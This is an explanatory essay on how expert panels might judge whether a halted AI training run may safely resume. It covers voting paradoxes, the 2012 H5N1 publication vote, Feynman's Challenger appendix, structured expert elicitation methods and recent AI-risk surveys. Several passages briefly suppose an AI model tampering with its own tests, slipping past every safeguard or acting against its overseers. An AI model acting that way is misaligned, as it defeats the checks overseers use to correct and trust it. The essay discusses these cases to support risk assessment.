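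### When the reasons pass and the verdict fails

A panel that votes on its reasons as well as its verdict can contradict itself. For example, a smaller panel of three members, X, Y and Z, might agree that resuming is safe enough only if both the tests of the model are reliable and the safeguards would hold.

| Member | Are the tests reliable? | Would the safeguards hold? | Is it safe enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
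| X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Y | Yes | No | No |
| Z | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three members accept that the tests are reliable, two accept that the safeguards would hold, and two deny that resuming training is safe. Each member's views are consistent, but the panel's majority positions contradict one another. Training resumes if the chair puts the two conditions to a vote and draws the conclusion from the results, but stays halted if she holds a vote on safety directly. A chair who knew the members' views could therefore determine the result by choosing what they vote on.

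Legal scholars noticed this in courts with several judges and named it the doctrinal paradox. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can turn every possible set of consistent individual views into a complete and consistent collective view if it gives all members equal weight and applies the same rule to every statement.

The problem gets worse as the list of conditions grows. If a panel has five members and five conditions, and each member doubts a different condition, every condition passes four to one, yet all five members think resuming is unsafe. When a decision could kill a million people, this is a strong reason for the panel to vote on the verdict itself, and to agree to do so before anyone knows how members will vote.

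The votes on the conditions are still worth publishing. Engineers can see from them what to fix, and if one condition later fails, outsiders can see whose verdict should change. Publishing them also makes it harder for the majority to misstate its reasons. Y and Z both vote "not safe enough", but two of the three members would reject the argument of a joint opinion that blamed unreliable tests, so Y and Z would have to write separately.

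### Twelve to six on bird flu

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government on research that others could misuse, held a vote of this kind in March 2012. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the animals researchers usually use to study how flu spreads among people. In late 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish both papers with key details removed. The teams then revised the papers and presented new data, and the government asked the board to review them again.

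NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. The majority was exactly two-thirds of the 18 voting members, so one switched vote would have taken it below two-thirds.

The report gives both sides' reasons, which contradict each other on a matter of fact. The majority concluded that the mutations in the papers did not appear to produce viruses that were both highly pathogenic and able to spread between ferrets through the air. The minority concluded that Fouchier's mutations did appear to do so, and that his paper was "immediately and directly enabling" for anyone who wanted to misuse it. The majority also saw a benefit for monitoring wild viruses, but the minority thought that attention to these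 mutations might distract from more important ones in nature. Both sides agreed on the need for better policies and a way to share sensitive results with selected researchers.

Neither side gave a probability, and the six dissenters did not sign their statement. Two weeks later, someone leaked a letter by one of them, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, to the press. According to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012), Osterholm argued that officials at the National Institutes of Health had arranged a one-sided meeting. He wrote that the experts who discussed how easily others could copy the work did similar research themselves, and that nobody from front-line surveillance spoke. CIDRAP News belongs to the research centre that Osterholm directed. A second dissenter, the retired judge Susan Ehrlich, said that the letter made "very valid points".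 CTV News named a third, the microbiologist David Relman.

The NIH rejected the charge. Amy Patterson, the official Osterholm had written to, replied that the agenda's only aim was a rigorous scientific discussion. She added that members had received a draft for comment on 21 March and that her staff could find no feedback from him, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*.

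By Condorcet's reasoning, if 18 independent members each had a 60% chance of being right, the majority in a 12-to-6 vote would be right about 92% of the time. But these members had spent two days together listening to the same speakers. If the speakers were one-sided, as Osterholm complained, many of the twelve majority votes could share a single mistake.

The options available to the board also mattered. Maher reported in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* that officials had decided it would be too difficult to publish a redacted version and give vetted experts the rest. That ruled out the compromise the board had chosen a few months earlier, so members could only vote for or against publication. An AI panel that may only answer yes or no, without attaching conditions, would be in the same position.

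### A factor of 33 million

The board had voted on publishing the research. A later argument about the same line of work concerned laboratory accidents, and this time the opponents put numbers on the risk. It took some pressure to get them. In June 2014 critics complained, in CIDRAP's *The case against 'gain-of-function' experiments* (2014), that they had published an estimate while supporters had offered only the word "safe". ("Gain-of-function" experiments give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily.)

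*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) used accident records to estimate the risk that such research would cause a pandemic. US laboratories licensed to handle dangerous pathogens had reported four staff infections in high-containment facilities over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year per laboratory. Simple models of flu gave a 5% to 60% chance that one such infection would spread around the world. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic for each year that a laboratory does this research. *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015) gives a corrected estimate of 20 million to 1.6 billion deaths from such a pandemic.

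Fouchier replied in January 2015 in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. Using the same accident records, he estimated that his own laboratory, where ten people had access, would cause an infection that spread to others far less than once in 33 billion years. His estimate differs from his critics' upper figure by a factor of 33 million, far more than the spread on the nine-member panel.

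Both sides showed their working, so anyone can see why their conclusions differ. The right-hand column gives the objections from Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, which was published alongside the letter it answers.

| Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | Reduction | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| None of the recorded infections was viral, and only ten people have access | about 14-fold | The total also includes bacterial and lower-security laboratories |
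| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10-fold | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | about 3-fold | The accident records already include many vaccinated staff |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5-fold | The records already reflect prompt treatment |
| Vaccinated and treated staff would shed less virus | 100-fold | Five- to eightfold at best |
| Quarantine | 100-fold | Someone has to notice the infection first |
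| The virus is adapted to ferrets, not people | 2-fold | He had earlier presented the work as relevant to human pandemics |

The reductions multiply to about 40 million, which matches the gap apart from rounding. On a logarithmic scale, the two factors of 100 account for more than half of the gap. Both depend on whether the laboratory notices an infection before it spreads. That question is much narrower than whether the research is safe, and accident records could help answer it.

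The reply also raised a problem with multiplying the failure rates of safeguards. In three recent accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), dangerous material left the high-containment laboratory because staff wrongly believed that it was harmless or uncontaminated. A mistake like that bypasses the cabinets, the vaccinated staff and the quarantine all at once. If it had even a one-in-a-million chance each year of starting a pandemic, it would contribute over 30,000 times as much risk as Fouchier calculated in total. If A and B on the AI panel reached one in ten thousand by multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards, they should likewise say what happens if the model finds a single way past them all.

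Fouchier reasonably objected that an average over all laboratories is a poor guide to an unusually careful one, and Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that impartial assessors should give some credit for the extra precautions. The ferret results also help with the earlier dispute about what the mutations did. All six ferrets that received wild or ferret-transmissible virus directly into the windpipe died, but none of the six that caught an engineered virus through the air did. With so few animals, Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated, the true death rate from airborne infection could still be as high as 46%. The windpipe result is more worrying than the airborne one, and the 12-to-6 vote count doesn't reflect either.

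### Feynman's appendix

In 1986 the physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. He signed the main report, so his appendix to it was not strictly a dissent, but like a good dissent it put one member's findings on the record under his own name.

Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The high figures came from working engineers and the low ones from NASA's management. He noted that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

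He found the same spread for the main engines alone. Management put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, at 1 in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. If these four had voted on whether the risk was below 1 in 1,000, they would have tied, and one more manager's vote would have produced a verdict that the engines were safe. The count would also have hidden the fact that the two lowest estimates came from the agency's managers and the company that built the engines.

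Feynman also explained why he distrusted the low figures. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights, in one case to a depth of one-third of the radius. Because a seal failed in tests only when cut three times as deep, officials spoke of a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so the damage was a warning that nobody fully understood them. He also criticized flying again because the last flight had survived, comparing it to taking comfort in Russian roulette because "the first shot got off safely".

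Later flights supported him. NASA flew 110 more shuttle missions and lost one, Columbia, in 2003. With a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, about one loss would be expected in 110 flights, while at 1 in 100,000 the chance of even one would have been about 0.1%. This is not a clean test because NASA had redesigned the boosters before those flights, but the redesign should have made the shuttle safer.

### What to put in a dissent

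The four outvoted members of the AI panel could write a joint dissent saying that the risk is too high, but it would have the same faults as a consensus report. Modest new safeguards could bring member F's risk estimate below the threshold, but not member I's. A minister who wanted to win over part of the minority could not tell from a joint dissent which members she could persuade.

Each dissenter should give their own probability, the step in the majority's reasoning they reject, and the evidence that would change their mind. Each member of the majority should also give a probability and the evidence that would change their mind, since E's estimate is a fifth of F's but a hundred times A's. The six members of NSABB's minority gave good reasons but no names or probabilities, so readers can't tell whether they feared a likely disaster or a remote one.

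When votes and dissents will be published, members may prepare for a public fight instead of listening to each other. A majority that can outvote its opponents also has less reason to address their concerns than one that needs their signatures. If the vote is close, the published names show the losing side whom to lobby or attack. Anonymous statements would protect members, but readers could not check those members' expertise or financial interests. Signed statements seem worth these drawbacks when the question is this serious.

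### Whether dissents change later decisions

There is little evidence that dissents change later decisions. The best-known examples come from courts. In 1896, Justice John Marshall Harlan was the only US Supreme Court justice to oppose a ruling that allowed racial segregation on trains. The court rejected segregation in public schools in 1954, after decades of campaigning and litigation that probably mattered more than his dissent. Famous dissents are also a biased sample, because people remember the ones that later generations agreed with.

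On bird flu, the government quickly sided with the majority. The health secretary had accepted the board's recommendations by 20 April 2012, three weeks after the vote, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. Policy later moved towards the six dissenters' concerns, but the events don't show that the dissenters influenced it. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* recounts that the government paused new funding for experiments of this kind in October 2014 and lifted the pause in December 2017, after creating a system for reviewing them. But the majority had also asked for detailed analyses of risks and benefits before any more such experiments, and the pause came a few months after news of accidents at the CDC. The researchers themselves had agreed to a temporary halt in January 2012, before the vote, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies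 for Research Using Pathogens* describes.

The shuttle is a more discouraging case, because Feynman's appendix was famous. Insulating foam had repeatedly broken off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle on earlier flights, and because those flights had survived, managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. On Columbia's last flight, a piece of foam broke a hole in the wing, and seven people died as the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere. Managers had repeated, about a different part, the reasoning Feynman had criticised 17 years earlier.

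Dissents would probably have more effect if somebody had a duty to act on them. For example, G might write in her dissent that she expects outside monitors to catch the model tampering with its own tests within three months if training resumes. The panel could agree in advance to suspend the run and vote again if that happened.

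## How structured expert elicitation works

Structured expert elicitation collects each panel member's estimate and the reasons for it, whereas a five-to-four vote uses only whether each estimate is above or below 2%. The panel sets the rules for the elicitation before anyone gives a number. Engineers began using the method on a large scale in the 1970s, for questions that measurements couldn't answer.

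### One elicitation, step by step

The organisers start by defining the event precisely enough that a stranger could later check whether it happened. "Catastrophe from AI" is too vague. A usable version might be "Within ten years of the restart, at least a million people die in an event that a named commission of inquiry attributes mainly to a model from this training run." This still doesn't settle whether an attack counts if terrorists use the model to design a virus. Two members who interpret the definition differently could give estimates a factor of ten apart even if they expect the same future.

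Everyone then gets the same evidence. For the AI panel, this would include test results, a description of the safeguards, reports on the July 2026 attack, and each side's best short case.

Each member works alone and writes down three numbers: the lowest plausible probability, the highest plausible probability and a best estimate. Giving the lowest and highest first makes it harder to settle on a favourite figure and draw a narrow range around it. E might write 0.2%, 4% and 1%. A minister would want to know that her range crosses the 2% threshold, which her recorded vote of "safe enough" doesn't show.

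A facilitator, who gives no estimate, shows the members a chart of all nine sets of estimates without names. The chart needs a logarithmic scale, on which every factor of ten takes up the same width, because A's 0.01% and C's 0.1% would both look like zero on an ordinary scale.

The members then discuss their reasons, but they don't have to agree. The facilitator asks what could justify the highest and lowest figures, and looks for misunderstandings and for evidence that some members have missed. F may find out, for example, that only he counted the terrorists' virus.

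After the discussion, the members answer again in private. If F cuts his estimate from 5% to 3%, he doesn't have to admit it in front of the people he has just argued with. The organisers then combine the second-round answers using a formula they chose at the start, and publish the individual answers beside the result.

The second round can also make the group look more certain without adding any information, if members move towards the middle only because most of the others are there. Asking members to give a reason for each change catches some of these cases.

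### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

In the classic Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s and 1960s, the experts never meet. A coordinator sends them questionnaires in rounds until their answers settle. This prevents a prominent expert from dominating the group, but written comments are a slow way to discover that two people have read a question differently.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is closest to the steps above. Experts make private estimates, discuss them, and make second private estimates, which are then combined mathematically. *Who to Trust?* (Hemming and Burgman, 2018) recommends the protocol to ecologists who must make decisions with poor data, for example about koala populations. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested it remotely on questions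 about natural resources. The pooled answers were almost always better than those of individuals. The second round helped clear up ambiguous wording and improved the answers further.

The Sheffield method, SHELF, also begins with private judgements. After the discussion, the group has to agree on a single probability distribution that a rational, impartial observer would hold after listening to everyone, though the experts don't have to hold it themselves. Member A and Member I might both accept that such an observer would settle around 2%. But the panel needs to know whether the probability is above or below 2%, and members would haggle over that figure much as they would over a sentence in a consensus report.

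### Cooke's classical model

Most of these methods give every expert an equal say. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by how well they perform on a test, a method he called the classical model. Each expert answers the panel's main questions and some test questions from the same field. The organisers know the test answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. A test question for the AI panel might be how many of 500 tasks a certain model completed in an unpublished trial.

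For each question, the expert gives a low value, a median and a high value. She thinks the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below the low value and a 5% chance of exceeding the high one. The three values divide the scale into four bands. If she is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest band, 45% in each of the two middle bands, and 5% in the highest.

The calibration score measures how closely her record matches that pattern. For each band, the analyst takes the share s of answers that fell into it and the share p that should have, and calculates s × ln(s/p), counting an empty band as zero. The analyst then adds up the four results and multiplies the sum by twice the number of questions. For a perfectly calibrated expert, this total roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the probability that such an expert would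 get a total at least this high by chance. A score of 0.7 is therefore no cause for concern, but a score of 0.002 means that chance is an unlikely explanation for her record.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score. It compares her answer with a flat distribution over a scale wide enough to hold the true answer and everyone's estimates. For each band, the analyst calculates p × ln(p/q), where p is the probability assigned to the band and q is the share of the scale it covers, then adds the four results and averages the totals over the questions. The score rises as she concentrates her probability more tightly.

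An expert's weight is proportional to the product of her two scores. In the usual version, experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cutoff that makes the combined answer score best on the test questions.

Suppose the panel takes ten test questions. The table shows three members, and the weights exclude the other six. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that all three put their medians in the middle of the scale, half the true answers fall on each side, and the misses are split as evenly as possible.

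| | C | F | Member I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of catastrophe | 0.1% | 5% | 50% |
| Share of the scale inside the 90% range | 1/2 | 1/5 | 1/10 |
| True answers outside the range | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.37 | 1.15 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.003 |
| Weight without a cutoff | 67.9% | 31.3% | 0.9% |
| Weight with a calibration cutoff of 0.05 | 68.4% | 31.6% | 0 |

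C's ranges are wide, but they contain nine of the ten answers, as 90% ranges should. The other two experts give narrower ranges that miss the answer too often. Calibration matters far more than information here because the best calibration score is nearly 400 times the worst, while the information scores differ by less than a factor of five.

With the cutoff, the weighted average of the three estimates of catastrophe is 1.6%, so training may resume. Without the cutoff, Member I's estimate has a weight of less than 1% but still adds nearly half a percentage point, raising the average to 2.1%, just over the threshold. If C and F had swapped test results, the average with the cutoff would have been 3.5%.

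### Do the weights improve the answer?

Most experts do badly on such tests. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert Elicitation* (2018), report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate, their term for calibrated. This makes choosing experts on reputation alone hard to defend.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested whether weighting experts by their performance on test questions works better than weighting them equally. They used 33 studies, which had panels of 4 to 21 experts and between 7 and 17 test questions. On the questions used to set the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in every study but one, but that comparison favors performance weights. For a fairer comparison, they set the weights with 80% of the questions, scored the result on the remaining 20%, and repeated this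 for every possible split. Performance weights won in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in a thousand tries.

The weighted combinations had the advantage because their ranges were narrower. On the held-back questions, they were about twice as informative as the equally weighted combinations, but their calibration scores were only about three-quarters as high. That trade-off may suit engineers who need a usable figure, but a panel worried about a million deaths should hesitate before accepting a narrower range that fits the facts less well.

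Some experts seem to be consistently better than others, at least within one subject. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) tested whether good scores were just luck by repeatedly shuffling answers among the experts on each panel. If luck alone explained the scores, experts' scores on the shuffled panels would differ as much as they did on the real ones. The differences on the real panels were much larger.

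Critics have found weaker results. The decision analyst Robert Clemen held back one question at a time in 14 studies, and performance weights did better in nine, too few to rule out chance. Lin and Cheng later found no significant difference across 40 studies. Cooke replies that holding back single questions is biased against his method. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their average is 50%. If the tester holds back one tail, the first expert looks four times as good as the second on the remaining tosses. The weighted average for heads then rises to 68%, which leaves only 32% for the tail that was held back.

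The coin example answers that kind of test well, but other objections remain. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote much of the research that supports it, and in most of that research the method is judged by its own scores. Eggstaff and colleagues used a simpler measure, comparing medians, and found that the performance-weighted one was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions, although those millions come from reusing the same few dozen studies. The method can also fail badly, as in one of the 33 studies, where equal weights did better on average no matter how many questions were used to set the performance weights.

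The weights can also become extremely concentrated. In 12 of the 33 studies, Colson and Cooke found that the best-scoring combination was the same as the best single expert. A government that appointed nine people to represent a divided field might therefore get a result that reflects only one person's judgment.

### Two earthquake studies of the same reactors

Equal weights have their own problem, which nuclear engineers encountered in the 1980s. Two groups used experts to estimate how often earthquakes would shake nuclear power plants in the United States east of the Rocky Mountains. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory covered 69 sites for the government's nuclear regulator, and the Electric Power Research Institute, which the electricity industry funds, covered most of the same ones. Both published their results in 1989. For most sites, their mean estimates of the hazard differed significantly,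 but their medians were much closer.

The regulator, the Department of Energy and the industry institute then set up a committee of seven, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), to recommend a better method. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) warn in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* that when estimates span several orders of magnitude, one indefensibly high figure can outweigh all the others, "as it has in some studies". They don't name a study or an expert in that warning, though people often blame a single Livermore expert. On the AI panel, Member I's 50% similarly accounts for more than half of the average of the nine estimates.

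The committee blamed the differences more on procedure than on earth science. In past studies, experts had spent too little time arguing face to face, organisers had chosen equal weights in advance without checking whether they were appropriate, and nobody had been clearly responsible for the final result. The committee based this judgement on experience, not a full investigation. Budnitz and colleagues acknowledge that no completely satisfactory explanation ever emerged, and they chose to write better guidance instead of looking for past errors.

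For the hardest questions, they recommended putting a small team, called the technical facilitator/integrator, in charge. The team runs the discussions and takes responsibility for the final distribution. The experts must act as evaluators who weigh every serious model, not simply promote their own. They first give their own estimate and its uncertainty, then estimate what the whole scientific community would conclude if it had seen the same evidence and heard the same arguments. The team must represent the centre and range of that informed opinion rather than choose one view.

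This worked well in the committee's trial workshops. Experts who would each have chosen a different model of ground shaking gave very similar answers when asked to divide weights among all the models. But they had published models and earthquake records to work from. The AI panel would have far less to work from, and its members might disagree about the weights as much as they do about the risk.

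The integrator can also give less weight to an outlier, an expert whose estimate is far from the rest and who cannot support it with data or reasoning. Budnitz and colleagues describe an expert who was certain of earthquakes of the highest intensity throughout the northwestern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting would give his view a fifth of the total weight. If he admits that perhaps one specialist in a hundred agrees with him, the integrator can reduce that to a hundredth.

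There is little evidence for treating Member I the same way. Equal weighting gives Member I a ninth of the total weight, about 11%, while about a quarter of respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey put the risk from AI as a whole at 25% or more. That doesn't justify an estimate of 50% for one training run, but very high estimates are common enough in the field that an integrator can't dismiss Member I as eccentric. An integrator who represents the field faithfully will also reproduce any mistake that most of the field is making.

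The process is slow and expensive. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes four levels of study under the committee's guidelines, each more complex and costly than the last. A formal panel with an integrator belongs to the highest level. The committee allowed several months for planning and several more before the second workshop. If the halt on training expires before the panel reaches a verdict, the default outcome applies.

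### Ice sheets and the worst case

Elicitation can provide a worst-case estimate when a consensus report has none, as it did for sea-level rise. The IPCC's 2007 range had left out faster ice flow. Jonathan Bamber, a glaciologist, and Willy Aspinall, a specialist in volcanic risk, asked ice-sheet experts for their own probabilities and combined them with Cooke's method. Their results, published in 2013, gave a median contribution from ice sheets of 29 centimetres by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 84 centimetres.

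They repeated the exercise with colleagues who included Cooke and Michael Oppenheimer, one of the critics of the 2007 range. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) advise coastal planners to consider a total rise of more than two metres this century. Under high emissions, such a rise fell within the 90% range of the experts' combined estimates, which means they gave it at least a 5% chance. Bamber and colleagues say a rise of that size is more than twice the upper figure in the IPCC's previous report. With 5°C of warming, the experts gave a 5% chance that the ice sheets alone would add more than 7.5 metres by 2200.

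The experts also judged how strongly the different processes were correlated. If East and West Antarctica tend to lose ice quickly in the same futures, very large rises in sea level are more likely than if their losses were independent. Accounting for such correlations raised the estimates by roughly 15%. The same question applies to AI safeguards that could fail together.

Each expert had to give a high value as well as a median, so the results still showed the extreme outcomes. The experts did not have to negotiate wording about the worst case, and readers could see how likely the group thought it was.

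The numbers may still be wrong. Nobody will be able to check the forecasts for 2100 for decades, and in one of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, a study of ice sheets, performance weights scored about 12% lower than equal weights on held-back questions. A 5% tail is also fairly ordinary compared with the AI panel's estimates, since five of the nine are 1% or lower.

### What test questions cannot test

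Colson and Cooke point out that people turn to experts when other data do not exist, which makes it difficult to measure how accurate the experts are. Events sometimes provide the missing data, as they did on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, where a volcano erupted on and off from 1995. Scientists there used Cooke's method for years, and the observatory's elicitations produced extensive data on how well its experts performed. A panel on AI catastrophe has no comparable record of its experts' performance.

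Its organisers could still write sensible test questions, such as how many tasks a new model will complete, how many serious incidents developers will report next quarter, or how long outside testers will need to break a safeguard. Good answers would show that a member understands present systems and knows the limits of that knowledge. But the probability of a million deaths also depends on whether a much more capable model would act against its overseers, and whether people would notice and stop it in time. A member could forecast every test result well and still be badly wrong about both. Cooke's supporters can fairly reply that a relevant test is better than none, and that if an expert is wildly overconfident about today's models, there is reason to be cautious about that expert's other forecasts.

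The scores also don't test the experts' probabilities for extreme outcomes, which is where the panel disagrees most. They depend only on the 5%, 50% and 95% points, so two experts who give the same three values get the same score, even if the first gives a far more extreme outcome a chance of one in 10,000 and the second gives it one in 50. Checking such small probabilities directly takes many questions. If events that the first expert calls one in 10,000 really happen one time in 100, the organisers would need about 300 independent questions about such events to have a 95% chance of seeing even one happen.

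If the panel uses performance weights anyway, it should publish the result with and without them. For C, F and Member I, the plain average is 18%, about eleven times the weighted figure of 1.6%. The minister needs to know that this difference, and therefore the permission to resume, came from answers to ten questions that were not about catastrophe.

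## What structured elicitation has found about AI catastrophe

Several research teams have run structured elicitations on AI catastrophe. None produced a figure that the panel could simply adopt, but their results indicate where experts disagree and how much a probability estimate depends on the question asked.

### 272 experts and 24 risks

The largest structured elicitation is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study that Alexander Saeri and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere ran in three rounds between September and November 2025 and published in June 2026. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and each needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. They included university researchers, government policymakers, risk specialists from financial firms and staff of the British and South Korean AI safety institutes,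 according to *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT's summary for general readers.

The team divided AI risk into 24 types, from loss of privacy to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and asked experts only about the types they knew well. Between 34 and 163 people rated each type. For each type, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by September 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", included the million deaths or $100 billion in losses already mentioned, as well as intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy.

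The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and companies add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 types under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five types and at 5% or more for all 24.

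| Type of risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI acting against human goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

The study's definition of catastrophe is much broader than the panel's, so these figures are less alarming than they look beside the panel's 2% threshold. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage and killed fewer than 2,000 people. A cyberattack as costly as Katrina would count as a catastrophe in the study but not for the panel.

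The study's figures are also averages. The 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how precisely the study measured the average, not how far apart the experts were. The nine members of the invented panel average 9.6%, close to the study's 10% mark, although five of them give 1% or less.

The estimates for the 24 types also can't be combined into one overall probability. If 18 catastrophes each had an independent 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The MIT team warns against reading the results this way, because it didn't ask for the combined probability and the catastrophes are probably correlated. Some types also overlap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

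When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk instead of just AI. If they hardly changed, he suggested, AI might only have become associated with dangers that existed anyway. This is a good question to ask about false information or the centralisation of power, which are much older than AI. The panel faces a similar problem because it must judge how much risk resuming this training would add.

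### Where the experts still disagreed

The main text of *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes the final answers but gives no figure for how much answers changed between rounds. To save the experts effort, the organisers pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged. The supplementary files show feedback on the severity of harm only for the third round, so the experts may have had just one chance to revise their probabilities of catastrophe.

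After the last round, the experts' typical estimates clustered around "substantial" harm, meaning up to 99 deaths or $100 million in losses. They still disagreed most about the extremes, and gave sharply different probabilities of catastrophe. They disagreed less about risks such as cybercrime, where historical records can partly anchor an estimate, than about risks with no such history, such as dangerous capabilities or AI acting against human goals. On this last risk, one expert doubted that any current AI tool could form its own goals, while others thought deceptive abilities had already been well demonstrated. The MIT team concludes that the Delphi method exposes such disagreements but does not resolve them.

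The team acknowledges that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry more than other experts, and that each rated their own specialty, where they may worry most. Only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company.

### The tournament of 2022

Three years earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which lasted from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, roughly half were specialists in the dangers concerned, and the rest were superforecasters, generalist forecasters with a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions.

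In the design described in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then in separate online groups of superforecasters and specialists, and later in mixed groups. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would be settled by 2024 or 2030. On the long-range questions, which nobody can score yet, they rewarded people for predicting the other participants' forecasts. They also encouraged arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*.

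The two groups disagreed most about AI. The table shows each group's median forecast. "Catastrophe" here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" means fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | Specialists | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
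| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The ratio is largest for the shortest period, which is a problem for a panel that has to judge the next ten years. Longterm Wiki reports the tournament's extinction figures in its summary of the Institute's work. The introduction to the MIT study cites the tournament for "roughly a 3% chance" of extinction from AI this century, but that is the specialists' figure, which was eight times the superforecasters'.

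Months of debate barely narrowed the gap. Few participants changed their forecasts much, even though they wrote millions of words and had money at stake. The Institute called this puzzling and later recruited 22 people with opposed views to find out what kept them from agreeing.

### Has either group earned more weight?

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but not on the AI questions.

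Four of the questions were about how good AI would become. Three were about scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, and the fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI did better on all four than most participants had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that specialists gave these results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. For the Olympiad gold, which AI systems reached in July 2025, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

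The specialists gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results depended largely on how quickly language models would improve. Counted as a single question, they favour the specialists by perhaps three to one. If they were independent, they would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1.

Green technology, by contrast, progressed more slowly than either group had forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the specialists. In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but they were more accurate only on AI.

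Most individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen. The no-change rule is a poor guide for the AI panel because it would miss the first catastrophe, however accurate it had been until then.

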